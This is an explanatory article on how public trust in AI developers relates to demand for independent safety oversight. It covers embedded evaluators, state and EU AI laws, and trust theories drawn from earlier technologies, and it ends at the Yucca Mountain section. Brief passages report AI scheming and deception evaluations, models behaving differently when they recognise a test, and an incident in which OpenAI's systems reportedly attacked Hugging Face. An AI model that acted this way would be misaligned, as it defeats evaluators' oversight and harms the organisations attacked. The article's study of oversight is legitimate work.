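# Public Trust in AI Developers and the Demand for Independent Safety Oversight

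## Trust, independent oversight and the two questions

Public trust in AI developers is ordinary people's willingness to rely on the companies that build and release advanced AI models without checking up on them. Independent safety oversight is the testing, inspection or approval of AI systems by a body that the developer does not control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), a national survey of US adults, found that 24% of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards.

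The two percentages cannot establish that Americans want checks because they distrust the companies, but they narrow the possibilities. Only 9% of respondents opposed the standards. Even if all of them were among the 24% who trust company leaders, they would make up only 9 in 24, or 38%, of that group, so most people who trust the leaders did not oppose outside standards. The published totals are also consistent with all the opponents coming from the distrusting majority, perhaps because they distrust whoever would set the standards as well. In that case, trust would go together with more support for checks.

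The first question is whether high trust in AI developers or governments lowers public support for outside safety checks. The claim that it does is the suppression hypothesis. If it is true, a company that wins public confidence through good products or good publicity will face less pressure to submit to inspection, whether or not it has earned that confidence. The second question is whether distrust leads people who do want checks to ask for measures poorly suited to the danger, such as rules that would miss the main risks or overseers who could not do the job.

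### What trust is, and in whom

Trusting a person or organisation means being willing to rely on it without checking, because one expects it to be competent and well-intentioned. People who doubt either a company's competence or its intentions will be wary of it. Surveys of the public can measure how much people trust a company, but not whether it is trustworthy, meaning whether it deserves that trust.

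An episode from autumn 2026 shows the gap between them. In September, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme OpenAI announced two months later fell far short of that. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Members of the public who believed the September promise were trusting OpenAI. Whether OpenAI deserved that trust depended on contract terms that few of them will ever read, which is a large part of the case for independent review of those terms.

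Pollsters also do not always separate the different people, institutions and technologies that respondents may trust. The Quinnipiac question was about the leaders of AI companies. A person can distrust those leaders and still trust a company's engineers, or trust the technology enough to use its chatbot every day and believe most of its answers. Trust in government is harder to interpret. Someone who trusts the government may feel that it already protects them, or may be more eager to give a public agency more power to check AI companies.

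Some people rely on an institution but are sceptical enough to want others to check it. Scholars call this critical trust. A patient, for example, may follow a doctor's advice and be glad that a medical board exists. Where critical trust is common, the suppression hypothesis should fail or hold only weakly.

### The outside checks that exist at the end of 2026

What people would get from the oversight they demand depends on the kind of check. Four kinds are in operation or in law: evaluators whom a developer invites to test a model, evaluators embedded in the company, government testing institutes, and statutory regulators. The first two are part of voluntary self-regulation, the safety steps that companies take without a legal requirement.

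An invited evaluator is an outside organisation that a developer allows to run its own tests on a model, usually shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such testing since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, as described in Apollo's *Scheming research*. The developer picks the evaluator, supplies the model and settles any fee. It also has a large influence on what the public learns. In its answers to a 2025 questionnaire, printed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reports outside findings in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model, "where possible and relevant". Some evaluators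 have negotiated better terms. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this sort. In all these arrangements, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

Apollo Research itself considers testing at this late stage inadequate, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Safety also depends heavily on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model does not assess. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

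The proposed remedy is embedded evaluation, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms. Six METR staff use Anthropic's equipment and offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

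There is no settled view on who should pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for the work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for stricter separation, with evaluators taking no payment that depends on their findings and having no other significant commercial business with the company. The second condition could be hard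 to meet for a consultancy whose business is helping other firms deploy AI.

The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments vary between assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces four: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks on site. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access does not compare with an employee's. Apollo has a larger team, with six people for four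 months, and according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo used that right on 4 December, when it said in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that it might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

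Still, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this, though he also holds that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's published terms don't give it the power to hold back a model. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the board committee, but its leverage comes from what it can tell the public.

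Government testing institutes are funded by the public rather than by developers, but they rely on developers for access to models. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both originally called the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's 2025 questionnaire answers listed both among the outside bodies it had worked with on testing. Neither institute was given legal power at its founding to demand access to a model or block its release, so developers cooperate by agreement. The institutes publish their own research, but their findings about a particular model may reach the public through the developer's system card, on the terms OpenAI described.

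Developers cannot decline statutory regulation. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, those at the leading edge of AI capability. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the details. From 1 January 2028, any frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

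In Illinois, the developer pays its own auditor, as a listed company pays its accountants. It does not fully control the results, because the bill includes rules on publishing them, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A compliance audit checks whether a company meets its legal duties, so a company with a dangerous model could still pass. Developers must separately report critical safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

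Other states do not require audits or are still preparing for them. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California already requires large developers to disclose how they manage risk. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that California has now added a public registry of AI auditors and a process for setting audit standards, and that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends these laws' emphasis on disclosure, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

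The European Union has the stronger enforcement power. Its AI Act mostly requires frontier developers to assess and disclose risks, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of it with the California and New York laws for that reason. But Articles 92 and 93 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allow the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model at public expense and to request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the rules for medicines, these powers do not require developers to get permission before release.

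### The parts of demand

Americans who tell pollsters they want independent safety standards might be picturing any of these arrangements, or an agency with powers that no existing body has. "Demand for oversight" therefore needs to be divided into parts.

Support is whether a person wants outside checks at all. Strictness is how far she wants them to go, from a published safety plan to a ban on release without approval. Choice of overseer is whom she wants to do the checking, such as a nonprofit, an audit firm, a national agency or an international body. Priority is how much the issue matters to her compared with others. Someone may favour AI audits but never let a candidate's position on them change her vote. Accepted tradeoffs are what she would give up for oversight, whether through slower progress, more expensive products or delayed medical uses. Quinnipiac raised one such tradeoff by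 asking about standards "even if it slows down AI development", but did not specify how much delay.

Trust could affect some of these parts and not others. Someone who trusts developers may support outside checks but prefer mild ones, run by evaluators the company picks, that don't slow new products. A survey that measured only support would count her alongside someone who wants a regulator with the power to shut a model down. So a finding that trust is unrelated to support does not rule out the suppression hypothesis, which may still hold for how strict people want the checks to be or how much delay they would accept.

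### When demand fits the risk

Demand for oversight is calibrated if it rises and falls with the actual risk and targets measures and overseers that could reduce that risk. Four tests follow from this definition.

Demand for oversight should follow the real risk. This is the hardest test to apply because experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so there is no agreed figure to compare with public opinion. Weaker versions are still usable, such as whether demand rises with evidence of danger and eases with reassuring evidence, or whether people want closer checks on the uses that specialists consider more dangerous. A public that wanted the same strictness for a spam filter and for a model that can break into computer networks would fail even a weaker version.

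The public should also demand measures that would help. Apollo argues that tests on the finished version of a model could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. If that is right, demanding more tests just before release would be a poor response to a real danger.

Safety checks take time and money and can delay useful products. A person whose demand for checks is calibrated accepts more expense and delay for a grave risk than for a slight one. Demand is not calibrated if a person would accept unlimited expense and delay, or would stop supporting checks as soon as anyone mentioned a price.

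Finally, demand should favor overseers with the expertise, access and independence to do the work, and some power to act on what they find. A government agency may have the legal authority but too few engineers, while a specialist nonprofit may have the engineers but work at the developer's invitation. Distrust may be especially misleading here, since someone who distrusts both companies and government may reject every overseer with a realistic chance of doing the job.

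### How to read the statistics

Much of the evidence on trust and oversight consists of correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together in a straight line. If trust in developers and demand for oversight correlate at −0.30, people with more trust tend to want less oversight, but only loosely. Squaring the figure gives 0.09, so trust accounts for 9% of the variation in demand. A standardised coefficient comes from a regression, which can include several predictors at once. It is measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, and gives the shift in the outcome when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. Suppose the coefficient for trust is −0.15 and answers on a 100-point scale of demand have a standard deviation of 20. Then someone one standard deviation higher in trust would,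 other things equal, score 3 points lower on demand. Neither number shows what causes what, since enthusiasm for technology could produce both trust in developers and dislike of regulation. The coefficient also depends on which predictors are held fixed. If trust lowers demand by making the risk seem smaller, a regression that holds perceived risk fixed will remove that effect and give a coefficient near zero.

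In a conjoint experiment, respondents see pairs of proposals, such as two plans for checking AI models, and choose one from each pair. The researcher randomly varies who does the checking, how strict it is and how long it delays a release, so a difference in how often people choose plans with a given feature is an effect of that feature. If people choose plans with a government overseer 54% of the time and plans with a company-appointed overseer 46% of the time, the effect of having a government overseer instead of a company-appointed one is 8 percentage points. The size of the effect depends on the alternative offered and the other features in the design, so an 8-point effect in one study and a 4-point effect in another need not conflict. The researcher does not randomly assign trust, so a finding that trusting respondents care less about strictness is a correlation.

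## Theories of how trust changes the demand for checks

People who believe that a company takes care have less reason to want an inspector. The suppression hypothesis rests on that thought, and a short formula helps to show when it holds. The formula is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but each theory below changes or challenges some part of it. A person supports a check when

(1 − t) × h × g × L > c

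Here t is the probability the person assigns to the developer taking proper care, and h is the chance of harm if it does not. g is the chance that the overseer catches the problem in time, L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost of the check, including any delay, in the same units as L.

The left-hand side is the loss that the person expects the check to prevent. Suppose h is 0.1, g is 0.5, L is 100 and c is 1. Someone whose trust in the developer, t, is 0.9 expects the check to prevent a loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 0.5. That is less than the check's cost of 1, so she does not support it. Someone with t at 0.5 expects it to prevent a loss of 2.5 and supports it. With these numbers, people support the check only if their t is below 0.8.

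Distrust of the overseer, by contrast, lowers demand for checks. If the person with t at 0.5 thinks the overseer has only a 0.1 chance of catching the problem, the value of the check drops from 2.5 to 0.5 and she no longer supports it, even though she is as wary of the company as before.

The size of the loss also matters. If L rises to 10,000 and g returns to 0.5, a person would turn the check down only if they put t above 0.998. Trust should therefore reduce demand for checks on faulty chatbots far more than for checks on models that might help someone start a pandemic. This may partly explain why most people in the Quinnipiac poll who trusted the leaders of AI companies did not oppose outside standards.

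Trust could also lead people to prefer milder checks without reducing their support for having some check. Suppose a mild check has g = 0.3 and cost 0.5, and a strict one has g = 0.6 and cost 2, with h and L as in the first example. People with t below 0.5 prefer the strict check, those with t between 0.5 and about 0.83 prefer the mild one, and those with higher t prefer none.

Trust in government can raise or lower the demand for checks. If the person with t at 0.5 trusts the government to run inspections well, she might put g at 0.9, which raises the value of the check from 2.5 to 4.5. But she may also believe that existing laws prevent most of the harm. If that belief lowers h from 0.1 to 0.02, the value falls to 0.9 and she sees no need for a new check.

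### Trust and the sense of risk

The formula treats h and L as facts that a person knows independently of whom she trusts, but hardly anyone can estimate either for an advanced AI model. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that people who know little about a hazard use trust as a shortcut. If they trust the authorities who manage it, they conclude that its risks are small and its benefits large. People who know a hazard well don't need the shortcut, so their trust should be unrelated to how risky they think it is. Ratings of 25 hazards by 91 participants fit this pattern.

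If the shortcut theory is right, trust reduces support for the check both directly and by making the technology seem less dangerous. Someone with trust t of 0.7 and perceived danger h of 0.1 expects the check to prevent a loss of 1.5 and supports it. If her trust also halves h to 0.05, the expected loss prevented falls to 0.75 and she no longer supports the check.

The theory's implications are less clear for people who feel they know AI because they use it every day. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's participants rated their own knowledge, and feeling knowledgeable about a chatbot is different from knowing whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. Daily users might come to rely on their own pleasant experience instead of the developer's reputation. Their views on checks would then have little to do with trust, but they would be no better informed about the worst risks.

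The psychologist J. Richard Eiser and his colleagues argued for the reverse order in 2002, suggesting that people may start with a general feeling about a technology, which shapes both their trust and their judgement of its risks. *Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) asked whether trust is a cause or a consequence of people's acceptance of genetically modified food. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* describes a related idea from George Cvetkovich and Timothy Earle, that most people find complex risk questions too hard and tiresome to analyse and rely instead on whether they feel in sympathy with the institution involved.

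People's general feeling about AI could make trust in developers and demand for oversight correlate even if trust has no effect on demand. Suppose that liking for AI correlates at 0.6 with trust and at −0.5 with demand, and that nothing else links the two. Trust and demand will then correlate at 0.6 × −0.5, or −0.30. In that case, a company could spend heavily on its reputation for safety without changing how many people want it inspected, while a new product that people like might raise trust and lower demand together. A single survey cannot easily separate this account from the shortcut theory, because both predict that people who trust developers see less risk. An experiment could distinguish them by changing people's trust without changing how they feel about AI, then measuring whether demand changes.

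### How people lose trust and regain it

Whether trust raises or lowers the demand for checks, that demand will change as trust does. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Part of his explanation is that bad events, such as accidents or lies, tend to be specific and visible, while good performance is hard to see. A nuclear plant that runs safely for a day does not make the news. Slovic saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that steadily destroyed trust, rather than as a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

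Trust can behave this way even when people are unbiased. Suppose that a careful company has a visible safety incident in 1% of years and a careless one in 10%. Someone who puts t at 0.9 and sees one incident should, by the rules of probability, lower t to about 0.47. A quiet year then raises it by only two percentage points, because quiet years are common at careless companies too. With the first set of numbers above, that person would oppose the check before the incident, then support it immediately afterwards and through the next 16 quiet years. For a danger that even a careless company would set off only once in a thousand years, a quiet year is almost no evidence that a company is careful.

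If Slovic is right, demand for oversight should jump after a scandal and then fall slowly. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, accept that bad news carries extra weight but think this only partly explains how trust changes. They point out that trust would soon disappear if people gave up on anyone who failed them once. They add that people believe news more readily when it fits what they already think. Admirers of a company can dismiss a scandal as an exception or a misunderstanding, and its critics can dismiss good news in the same way. On this account, bad news seemed stronger than good in studies of nuclear power partly because many participants already disliked nuclear power.

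On this view, an AI incident would mostly reinforce the opinions people already hold, but it should have more effect on people who are undecided. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) supports this exception with a British survey on genetically modified food, in which bad news still had more effect than good news on respondents with intermediate attitudes. While many people remain undecided about AI, the first serious scandals could shift demand for oversight more than later ones of the same size.

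Eiser and White also distinguish between events and policies. A policy covers many occasions, so it should be better evidence of how an organisation behaves than any single good deed. They advise organisations to build trust by announcing policies that bind their future conduct. But a developer can announce a safety policy quickly, and the public may trust the company more long before anyone can tell whether it is keeping to the policy. If the suppression hypothesis is right, demand for checks could fall in the meantime. Altman's September promise of access for evaluators was an announcement of this kind.

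### Trusting an institution and wanting it checked

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, found that trust and doubt are better described as two scales than as opposite ends of one. When they asked people about government regulation of five risks, the answers fell into two groups. One was general trust, which covered competence, care, fairness and openness. The other was scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies. Taylor-Gooby lists the statements that measured scepticism in a British survey of the same period, which were that the government twists facts to suit itself, listens too much to industry and alters its policies for no good reason.

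If the two scales are independent, a person can score high on both. Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007), in *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions*, based a model of critical trust on this combination. Poortinga and Pidgeon had already suggested that a society may often work better with critical but involved citizens than with fully trusting ones.

The formula can accommodate critical trust in two ways. First, trust may depend on the checks. Someone might put t at 0.9 for a company with inspections and at 0.6 for the same company without them. Her decision about inspections depends on the 0.6, which makes them worth 2, twice their cost. A pollster who asked only how much she trusts the company would record 0.9 and might wrongly expect her to oppose inspections.

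The other is that a law has to cover every developer, including those a person does not trust. Suppose she puts t at 0.9 for one company and 0.3 for another. Checking the first is worth only 0.5 to her, but checking the second is worth 3.5, so a rule that covers both and costs 2 is still worthwhile. David Hume made a more general version of this argument, writing that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave". One can accept Hume's principle without thinking that any particular official or AI company is dishonest.

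Critical trust may also apply to overseers. A 2003 report found that the public had high trust in Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, but understood little of its core functions, according to EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003). People saw it as independent of vested interests. If independence matters that much, people might trust an AI evaluator that takes no money from developers over a more expert one that does. Whether that trust would be justified depends on how much expertise the job needs.

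Some of what looks like critical trust may be resignation. Taylor-Gooby found that scepticism about genetically modified food tended to fall as trust rose among British graduates, but that the two rose together among less educated people. His explanation draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people without the means to leave or to complain have only loyalty left. Graduates expect their doubts to be answered before they will trust. People with less influence may doubt just as much but keep relying on the government because they see no alternative. Many people whose employers require them to use AI could be in a similar position, and their reliance on a company's product would be poor evidence that they do not want the company checked.

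### Why people may want regulators they distrust

Under the formula, a person who distrusts both companies and overseers has no reason to support a check. Yet people in countries with bad governments often want more government intervention. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) presents a mathematical model to explain why.

Families in the model first decide whether to raise civic or uncivic children. Once grown, each person can either do routine work, which yields nothing extra and harms nobody, or start a business. A business yields its owner between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A civic owner does no harm, but an uncivic owner does harm e to the community, such as by polluting or selling dangerous goods, where e is greater than 1.

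People then vote on whether to leave entry open or to require every would-be owner to get an official's permission. Officials come from the same population, so if 30% of people are uncivic, 30% of officials are too. Officials cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones, so civic officials turn everyone away because the risk of harm is too great. Uncivic officials sell permission. Civic applicants refuse to pay, and uncivic ones pay only if the business will yield more than the bribe. A bribe of b therefore attracts a share 1 − b of uncivic applicants. The official's income from bribes is proportional to b × (1 − b), which is largest when b is ½.

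Let u be the share of people who are uncivic. If entry is open, everyone starts a business, with an average yield of ½, and the uncivic owners do harm of u × e. The community's total is

½ − u × e

Under regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability u², and can afford the bribe, which happens half the time. These businesses yield ¾ on average and each does harm e, so the total is

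(u² ÷ 2) × (¾ − e)

Both expressions leave out a tiny bonus that the model gives civic owners to break ties. Voters choose regulation when the second total is larger than the first. Setting the two equal gives a quadratic equation, (e − ¾)u² − 2eu + 1 = 0, and its relevant solution is

u = [e − √(e² − e + ¾)] ÷ (e − ¾)

If e is 2, u is about 0.27, so voters switch to regulation once fewer than about 73% of people are civic. This threshold rises with the harm, from about 46% when e is just above 1 to about 95% when e is 10. As in the formula, when the possible harm is very large, only almost complete trust removes the demand for control.

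Corruption makes little difference to voters' decision to regulate. If all officials were honest and turned every applicant away, the total under regulation would be zero, and with e = 2 voters would regulate when fewer than 75% of people were civic. With corrupt officials, the threshold falls only to 73%.

That comparison still ties the honesty of officials to that of business owners. Aghion and colleagues defend the link with evidence that officials behave much like their fellow citizens, but a person's trust in AI companies can differ from her trust in government. The same arithmetic works with separate shares of uncivic owners and corrupt officials. With e at 2, voters regulate once 25% of owners are uncivic if officials are honest, and they still regulate once about 36% are uncivic if every official is corrupt.

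The vote affects what families teach their children. With open entry, being uncivic brings no advantage, and the small bonus leads families to raise civic children. Under regulation, uncivic people can buy their way into business and collect bribes as officials, so families raise uncivic children. The society ends up in one of two stable states, or equilibria. In one, everyone is civic, nobody wants regulation and the total is ½. In the other, everyone is uncivic and entry is regulated. When e is 2, the total in that second state is −0.625, compared with −1.5 if entry were open. A complete ban would raise the total to zero, so people who already live under corrupt regulation want even more regulation.

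This argument depends on how much a corrupt official still accomplishes. Because the bribe deters half of the uncivic applicants, g in the first formula never falls below 0.5. Refusing a permit takes no skill, but finding out that an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability takes considerable skill, and an incompetent evaluator might find almost nothing. The economic model can therefore explain demand for corrupt gatekeepers but not for incompetent inspectors. If its logic carries over to AI, people who distrust everyone should tend to favour blunt measures, such as bans and licences, that still have some effect when corrupt or incompetent officials run them.

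### Evidence for the model

Aghion and colleagues compared distrust with regulation in up to 57 countries. They measured distrust as the share of people who told the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, that one can't be too careful in dealing with others. They measured regulation by the number of steps legally required to open a business in 1999, on a logarithmic scale. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in regulation between countries. With income, education and population held fixed, a country where 80% of people are distrustful would have about 77% more steps than one where 40% are, or nearly 11 instead of 6.

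The strength of the link depends on the kind of regulation. Distrust accounted for only 11% of the variation in how rigid employment law is, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with rigid rules. In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2009) reported that distrust accounted for 65% of the variation in state regulation of minimum wages, but that comparison covered only 21 rich countries.

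The economists also looked at public demand for regulation, which can differ from the regulation a country has. In surveys from 1990 and 1996, about 92% of Russians and 78% of Spaniards wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with fewer than half of people in English-speaking and Nordic countries. Distrust accounted for a third of the variation between countries in support for wage control. Countries where more people wanted control also tended to have more rigid employment rules.

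The comparisons between individuals bear most directly on who wants AI companies checked. Aghion and colleagues used the World Values Survey to compare people within the same country, holding age, sex, education and income fixed. People with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale measuring support for more government responsibility. People with no confidence in civil servants scored about the same as everyone else (0.03 points higher, well within the margin of error). The economists conclude from results like these that distrustful people want state control even when they think the state is corrupt.

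The ten-point scale gives only modest support for that conclusion. Distrust of officials did not reduce the wish for government responsibility, as the formula would suggest, but it did not increase it either, and the effect of distrusting companies was small. The question also asked whether people or the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, which is closer to welfare than to inspection. A 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries gives better support. People who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely to think a planned economy might sometimes be preferable, and people who distrusted foreign companies were 8 points more likely. However, respondents who distrusted the government of the day might have been thinking of the one that ran the old planned economy.

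The economists used the fall of communism to test whether regulation also affects trust. They treat it as a sudden loss of state control in societies where trust was already low, and their model implies that corruption should then rise, people should ask for more control and trust should fall further. In the 2006 survey, 81% of households said that corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the view that competition is harmful spread more in formerly communist countries than in rich democracies. The evidence that trust fell was weaker. Distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more than in rich democracies, but distrust of other people in general rose only 2.5 points more, a difference too small to separate from chance. Relative to people over 65, however, 16- to 24-year-olds became significantly more distrustful of others than the same age group did in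 rich democracies.

In the same countries, older people were more trusting than the young yet more in favour of government ownership of business, which complicates any simple link between trust and demand for checks. Aghion and colleagues explain this by self-interest, since retired people gain little from new businesses but are still harmed by dishonest ones. Similarly, people who gain nothing from faster AI progress would have little to lose from strict checks, whatever they thought of the developers.

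No clean test is available of whether distrust causes regulation. Researchers would need something that changes trust and affects regulation in no other way. Countries' inherited legal systems do not meet this condition, because the Europeans who carried their laws to the colonies also carried their beliefs, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with French-style legal systems also tend to have both heavier regulation and less trust, so legal history, rather than public demand, may explain part of the correlation.

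The correlation between distrust and regulation disappears among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to formerly communist countries that combine low trust with light regulation, which they say have not yet reached an equilibrium. That may be true, but a theory that can set aside its exceptions this way is hard to refute. The data do not settle why distrust would lead people to want regulation. The economist Paolo Pinotti also found, at about the same time, that distrust increases demand for regulation, but in his theory regulation succeeds in screening out bad companies. If he is right, distrustful people want regulators because they expect them to work, so evidence that a regulator is useless should reduce their support for it.

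### What the theories predict for AI

The theories differ most in what they predict about people who trust developers but might still want them checked, and about people who distrust the government. Except for the formula, researchers developed these theories for other hazards or for the economy as a whole, so the entries below extend them to AI.

| Account | High trust in developers | Low trust in developers | High trust in government | Low trust in government |
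|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative formula | Less demand, unless the possible loss is huge | More demand, if the overseer seems able | More demand for official checks, or less if people feel protected already | Less demand for official checks |
| Trust as a shortcut (Siegrist and Cvetkovich) | AI seems safer, so less demand, mainly among people who know little | AI seems riskier, so more demand | AI seems safer if people think the government manages it | AI seems riskier, so more demand |
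| Trust lost quickly (Slovic) | Less demand, until a scandal | More demand, for years | Faith in official overseers, until they fail visibly | Lasting doubt about official overseers |
| General feeling about the technology | Less demand, because people like AI | More demand, because people dislike AI | No separate effect | No separate effect |
| Critical trust (Pidgeon and colleagues) | Demand can stay high | Demand is high if some overseer seems credible | Support for official checks, with scrutiny of the officials | Doubt may extend to every overseer |
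| Civic and uncivic people (Aghion and colleagues) | Little demand | High demand | Slightly more demand | High demand remains if people distrust companies too |

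## Surveys on nuclear power, modified food and other earlier technologies

Researchers surveyed the public about trust and risky technologies for decades before anyone polled people about AI developers. They mostly measured how dangerous people thought a technology was, or whether people would accept it. Accepting a technology is different from wanting it regulated, since someone may accept nuclear power because inspectors watch the plants, or reject it even with inspections. Most of these surveys therefore test whether trust makes a technology seem safer, which is only one step in how trust might lower demand for oversight. A smaller set, mostly about energy and the environment, asked people which rules they would support.

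### Trust and perceived risk

A much larger repeat of Siegrist and Cvetkovich's study contradicts their claim that people use trust as a shortcut only when they know little. Their claim implies that trust should matter a great deal for AI, since hardly anyone knows how an advanced model works. For *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,070 people in 2022, of whom 446 were US residents recruited online and the rest were students in Germany and the Netherlands. They registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose a method after seeing the answers. Participants used seven-point scales to rate 33 hazards, including the 25 from the original study, on how risky and how beneficial each was for their country, how much they knew about it, and how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating it.

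People with more confidence in the authorities saw less risk, with a standardised coefficient of −0.16, or very roughly 0.3 of a point on the scale. The coefficient was −0.15 where people felt they knew little and −0.18 where they felt they knew a lot, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the one the shortcut theory predicts. The pattern was the same with only the original 25 hazards, and with the correlations that Siegrist and Cvetkovich had used. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result was a fluke of a small sample, or that people now rely less on authorities because they can look hazards up online. Under either explanation, trust would still affect how people see the risks of AI even when they feel well informed about it.

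Personal control may matter more than knowledge. In an analysis they had not planned in detail, Pauer and colleagues found a coefficient for trust of −0.13 where people felt they had less control over a hazard and −0.10 where they felt they had more. They suggest that people depend on powerful institutions when they cannot protect themselves. A chatbot user can check an answer or close the window, but she cannot stop a stranger from using a model to attack a hospital's computers. If the finding holds up, trust should affect her view of such an attack more than her view of a wrong answer. The gap between the coefficients is small, though, and a study designed to test it is still needed.

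These ratings measure trust in regulators, not in the companies they regulate. A passenger who thinks flying is safe because officials inspect the aircraft would probably object to ending the inspections. The negative coefficient is therefore weak evidence for the suppression hypothesis, even though trust and perceived risk are related in the direction the hypothesis requires.

People also distinguish between regulators. In the same survey, average confidence in the authorities was 5.3 for fire fighting, 3.9 for nuclear power and 2.6 for climate change. This seems to conflict with Poortinga and Pidgeon's 2003 study of five risks, which found that British views of government and its risk policies were "surprisingly similar" across the risks. The difference may be due to wording, because the British questions were about the government and its policies, while people asked about the authorities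 that regulate fire fighting or nuclear power think of different bodies. A specialised AI regulator might therefore win more or less confidence than the government that created it.

The strength of the link also varies between countries. In a 2003 study of Sweden, Britain, France and Spain, Mattias Viklund found that people with more trust tended to perceive less risk in all four countries, but the link was moderate in Sweden and Britain and weak in France and Spain. Much of the difference in perceived risk between countries was unrelated to trust.

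### Yucca Mountain

In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for the country's first permanent store of high-level nuclear waste. The Department of Energy was to build and run the store, and a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was to license it. Although the department was part of the government, its position resembled an AI developer's, since it was asking the public to accept a hazardous project that another body would supervise.

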